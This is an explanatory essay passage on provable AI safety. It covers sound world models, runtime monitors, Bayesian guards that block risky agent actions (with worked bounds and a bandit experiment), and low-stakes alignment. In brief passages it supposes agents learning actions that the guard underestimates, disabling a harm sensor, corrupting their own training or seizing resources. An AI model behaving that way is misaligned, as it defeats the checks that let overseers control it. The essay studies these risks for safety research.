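Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, doubts that such guarantees are possible outside well-understood, closed domains. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful. A sound model of a street, for example, has to include everything that pedestrians, drivers and the weather might do. Such a model may allow for a collision whatever the car does, in which case it can't be used to prove that the car is safe.

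The essay replies to earlier criticism of this kind, including a talk by Hatfield-Dodds. It argues that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature stays below 50 does not give the exact temperature, yet may be enough to prove that a specification holds. The essay also relies on a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming data and switches to a backup controller when they disagree. It argues that short horizons are enough, because the verifier only has to show over the next few steps that the system can still recover.

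The reply is right that exactness is unnecessary, as the vat's barrier function showed. But a bound such as "below 50" also needs evidence, and the essay's main example does not provide it. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that modelled the bat's soft rubber as three springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but the essay concedes that the approximation has no certified error bound.

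A monitor can be useful even to someone who has a guarantee, because a proof depends on assumptions and a monitor can test them. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of a monitor but goes too far in considering it pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. However, a monitor may detect a false assumption too late. For example, the car travelling at 20 m/s is meant to start braking at 5 m/s² when the wall is 40 m away. If its brakes deliver only 4 m/s² and the monitor first detects this when the car brakes, the monitor cannot prevent the car from hitting the wall at about 9 m/s.

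The argument for short horizons works where a fallback such as braking exists and engineers know the states from which it succeeds. An AI system that sends emails or publishes code may have no fallback that undoes these actions.

### Two Bayesian bounds on harm

A guard can use many theories of how the world works instead of a single world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guard that estimates the risk of each action just before the agent takes it and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Each theory has a prior weight, which is its probability before any data arrive, and a posterior weight, which is its probability given the data.

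Averaging over the theories can understate the risk. If the true theory has a weight of 1% and predicts that harm is certain, while the others predict no harm, the average risk is 1%. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is cautious but still plausible, and prove two bounds on the true risk.

The simpler bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For a given action, let h(τ) be the probability of harm according to theory τ, and w(τ) the theory's current posterior weight. The guard picks the theory τ′ for which w(τ′)·h(τ′) is largest. If the true theory τ\* is among the theories, then with probability 1 there is a number N such that, after N or more observations,

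h(τ\*) ≤ h(τ′).

By the choice of τ′, w(τ\*)·h(τ\*) ≤ w(τ′)·h(τ′). With enough independent data, the true theory's weight becomes the largest and stays so. Then w(τ′) ≤ w(τ\*), and the inequality follows.

The theorem doesn't specify N, so it sets no deadline, like a plain convergence claim. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 0.001 and predicts a 50% probability that full power sets the egg, while its only rival predicts 1%. Multiplying each theory's prior weight by its predicted probability gives 0.0005 for the true theory and about 0.01 for the rival. The guard therefore picks the rival and reports a risk of 1% for an action whose real risk is 50%.

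Suppose the two theories also disagree about a gauge, which reads "high" 60% of the time according to the true theory and 50% according to the rival. Each reading adds an average of 0.020 to the logarithm of the true theory's odds. The logarithm has to rise by about 3.0 before the guard picks the true theory, which takes about 150 readings on average. If the true theory's figure were 51% instead of 60%, it would take about 15,000. To calculate N, the developers would need to know how the truth differs from its rivals and to allow for unlucky runs of data.

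### A bound for all times at once

An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent. The posterior weight of the true theory may then never approach 1, and it can fall by chance. But Bengio and colleagues show that the reciprocal of this weight does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its initial value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ·P, where P is its prior weight.

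The guard for this case ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate of an action's risk is the highest one that any of the kept theories predicts. The theorem states that if

α < δ·P,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the guard's estimate, for any action at any time. The combined weight in the ranking is at most 1, so a theory whose weight stays above α always remains in the set.

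With a prior weight of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.00005. The chance of a failure at any point in the run is then at most 5%, however long the run lasts. But the guard has to consider every theory with a posterior weight of at least 0.00005, and any one of them can block an action. If the theories had equal weights, up to 20,000 of them could meet this threshold.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a cruder bound, which divides the largest product w(τ)·h(τ) by δ·P, or multiplies it by 20,000 in this example. If a theory with a weight of 0.01% predicts harm with certainty, the cruder bound on the probability of harm is 200%, which is uninformative.

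The developers choose the prior weight of every theory, but they do not know P, the weight of the true theory, because they do not know which theory is true. If they assume P is 0.001 and set α just below 0.00005, but P is really 0.0001, the theorem guarantees the bound with a probability of only about 50%. If P is 0.00001, the theorem gives no guarantee at all. A detailed theory of the real world would share the prior with an enormous number of alternatives, so its weight could be far smaller than this. If none of the theories is true, P is zero and no positive α satisfies the condition.

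A very small α protects against a small P but lets more far-fetched theories block useful actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it, much as a mentor replaces dangerous exploration in the learning theorems. Another open problem is that the guard would have to approximate the posterior weights with a neural network, and the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

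The guard may also learn the wrong meaning of "harm". One theory might describe when harm occurs, and another when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well. If the agent disables the sensor, the wrong theory will fit better. With a small enough α, however, the guard very probably keeps both theories until the sensor first fails. If the correct theory classes tampering as harmful, the guard can block the first attempt.

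### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guards on a simulated gambling machine, or bandit, with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and the agent can see them. A hidden pattern determines which features count, and each of these that is on adds 1 to the arm's average reward. The actual reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the agent dies, so pursuing high rewards is dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guard blocks all ten arms.

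There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. The simulation draws one at random, and the agent starts with equal weights on all of them. The true pattern therefore has a prior weight of about 0.001, a value the experimenters know in this artificial setting.

Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, the results showed a trade-off:

- With α close to 0, the guard rejected almost every action. Few agents died, but they earned little.
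- With α close to 1, the guard rarely intervened. Agents earned more up to a point but died often, and with a risk limit of 10% per action, the early deaths began to reduce the reward as well.
- With intermediate values, the guard did about as well as one that simply averages the theories' predictions.

A rough calculation shows why a small α is so restrictive. At the first step, the guard must allow for the pattern in which all ten features give reward. The explosion threshold, the expected average reward of the best arm, is about 4.1. Under that pattern, an arm with three features on could explode with a probability of about 13%, so even a guard that allows a 10% risk blocks every arm with three or more features on. In about 57% of episodes, all ten arms have at least three features on, and the episode ends before the agent acts.

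The averaging guard had no deaths when the risk limit was small, but the simulation draws the hidden pattern from exactly the distribution that the agent assumes, which is the most favourable case for averaging. The cautious guard is meant for cases where the prior gives too little weight to the truth. The experiment doesn't test those cases, so it doesn't show that the cautious theorem is unnecessary.

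Even a perfect guard can be deadly if its limit is too high. Bengio and colleagues included one that knew the hidden pattern and therefore the exact risk of every action. It prevented nearly all deaths when the limit was small, but many agents died when it allowed a 10% risk per action. If every one of 25 actions carries the full 10%, the chance of death is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

To keep the total probability of harm to 1%, the limit would have to be about 0.04% per action. The bound for dependent data holds at all times, but it guarantees only that the guard does not underestimate any risk. The risks that the guard permits still add up, and over n actions with a limit of C per action, the total probability of harm can be as high as δ + n·C.

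### Low-stakes alignment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed first studying what he calls low-stakes situations, in which no small number of decisions matters much. In these situations, people care only about an AI system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system meets unfamiliar inputs, it may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious.

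Formally, an AI system makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected total utility if it gives output y at step t and behaves as its designers intend at every later step. The number ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make to Uₜ, and k is the delay, in steps, before new data can affect the system's decisions. The goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times

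ρ·k·√T.

The argument turns the total loss into a sum of separate losses. Let Wₜ be the expected utility if the actual system makes the first t decisions and an aligned one makes the rest. The total loss is then

W₀ − W_T = (W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + … + (W_{T−1} − W_T).

The two situations in each bracket differ only in who makes decision t, so the bracket equals the expected loss in Uₜ from that decision. The sum is a regret of a kind that online learning theorists already know how to bound. If the loss functions are convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, training with small corrections after each decision keeps the regret of order √T.

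This last step is not a proof for neural networks, because their losses are not convex, but Christiano expects a similar bound to hold in practice. The argument also assumes that the designers can calculate Uₜ, and he regards finding a good enough objective as the main remaining difficulty.

Suppose the egg factory expects to produce a million batches, with one decision per batch, and retraining takes effect after ten decisions. Leaving out the constant, the bound is:

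| The most that one decision can cost | Bound on the total loss | Share of production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 batch | 10,000 batches | 1% |
| 10 batches | 100,000 batches | 10% |
| All 1,000,000 batches | 10 billion batches | 10,000 times the total |

In the last row, one bad decision can block the vat permanently. The bound still holds, but it is uninformative because the factory cannot lose more than it has. Running the factory longer makes this worse, because blocking the vat on the first day then causes a larger loss, and ρ grows in proportion to T.

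Fast, irreversible harm violates the low-stakes assumption. Christiano states that the assumption holds only if no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, and he does not expect this to be true in practice. In 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems during tests and training, so developers cannot assume the stakes are low just because they have not yet released a system.

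Slow harm can also be serious. Even if every large change takes thousands of small steps, the situation may gradually deteriorate if people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing. Retraining corrects only the mistakes that the objective captures.

*Learning with catastrophes* (paulfchristiano, 2019) defines a catastrophe as an event that people are unwilling to let happen even once. It gives an algorithm two scores: its probability of ever causing a catastrophe, and its total reward if it causes none. Keeping these scores separate prevents a high reward from making up for a catastrophe, which a single regret figure combining the two would allow.

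Christiano's method is meant to find catastrophes before the system acts in the real world. A judge, perhaps a team of people and AI systems, can examine any record of observations and actions, including an invented one, and decide whether it is catastrophic. Before each real episode, the designers would run the agent in every possible environment, train it on each catastrophe they find, and repeat until they find none. A competent learner would eventually stop causing catastrophes in these tests, but the number of environments grows exponentially, so nobody could complete the search.

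A practical version replaces the search with an adversary, a second AI system that invents situations in which the agent might fail. If the adversary loses a fixed number of games in a row, the real episode begins. This gives only statistical evidence, and the real world may contain a situation that the adversary would never invent. Christiano thinks this method cannot work on its own.

The method also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, calls this a strong assumption in a comment on the essay. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, some environments produce a catastrophe regardless of the agent's actions. The designers must then either limit what the environment can do, as engineers do when they bound disturbances in a safety proof, or have the judge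 count only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen.
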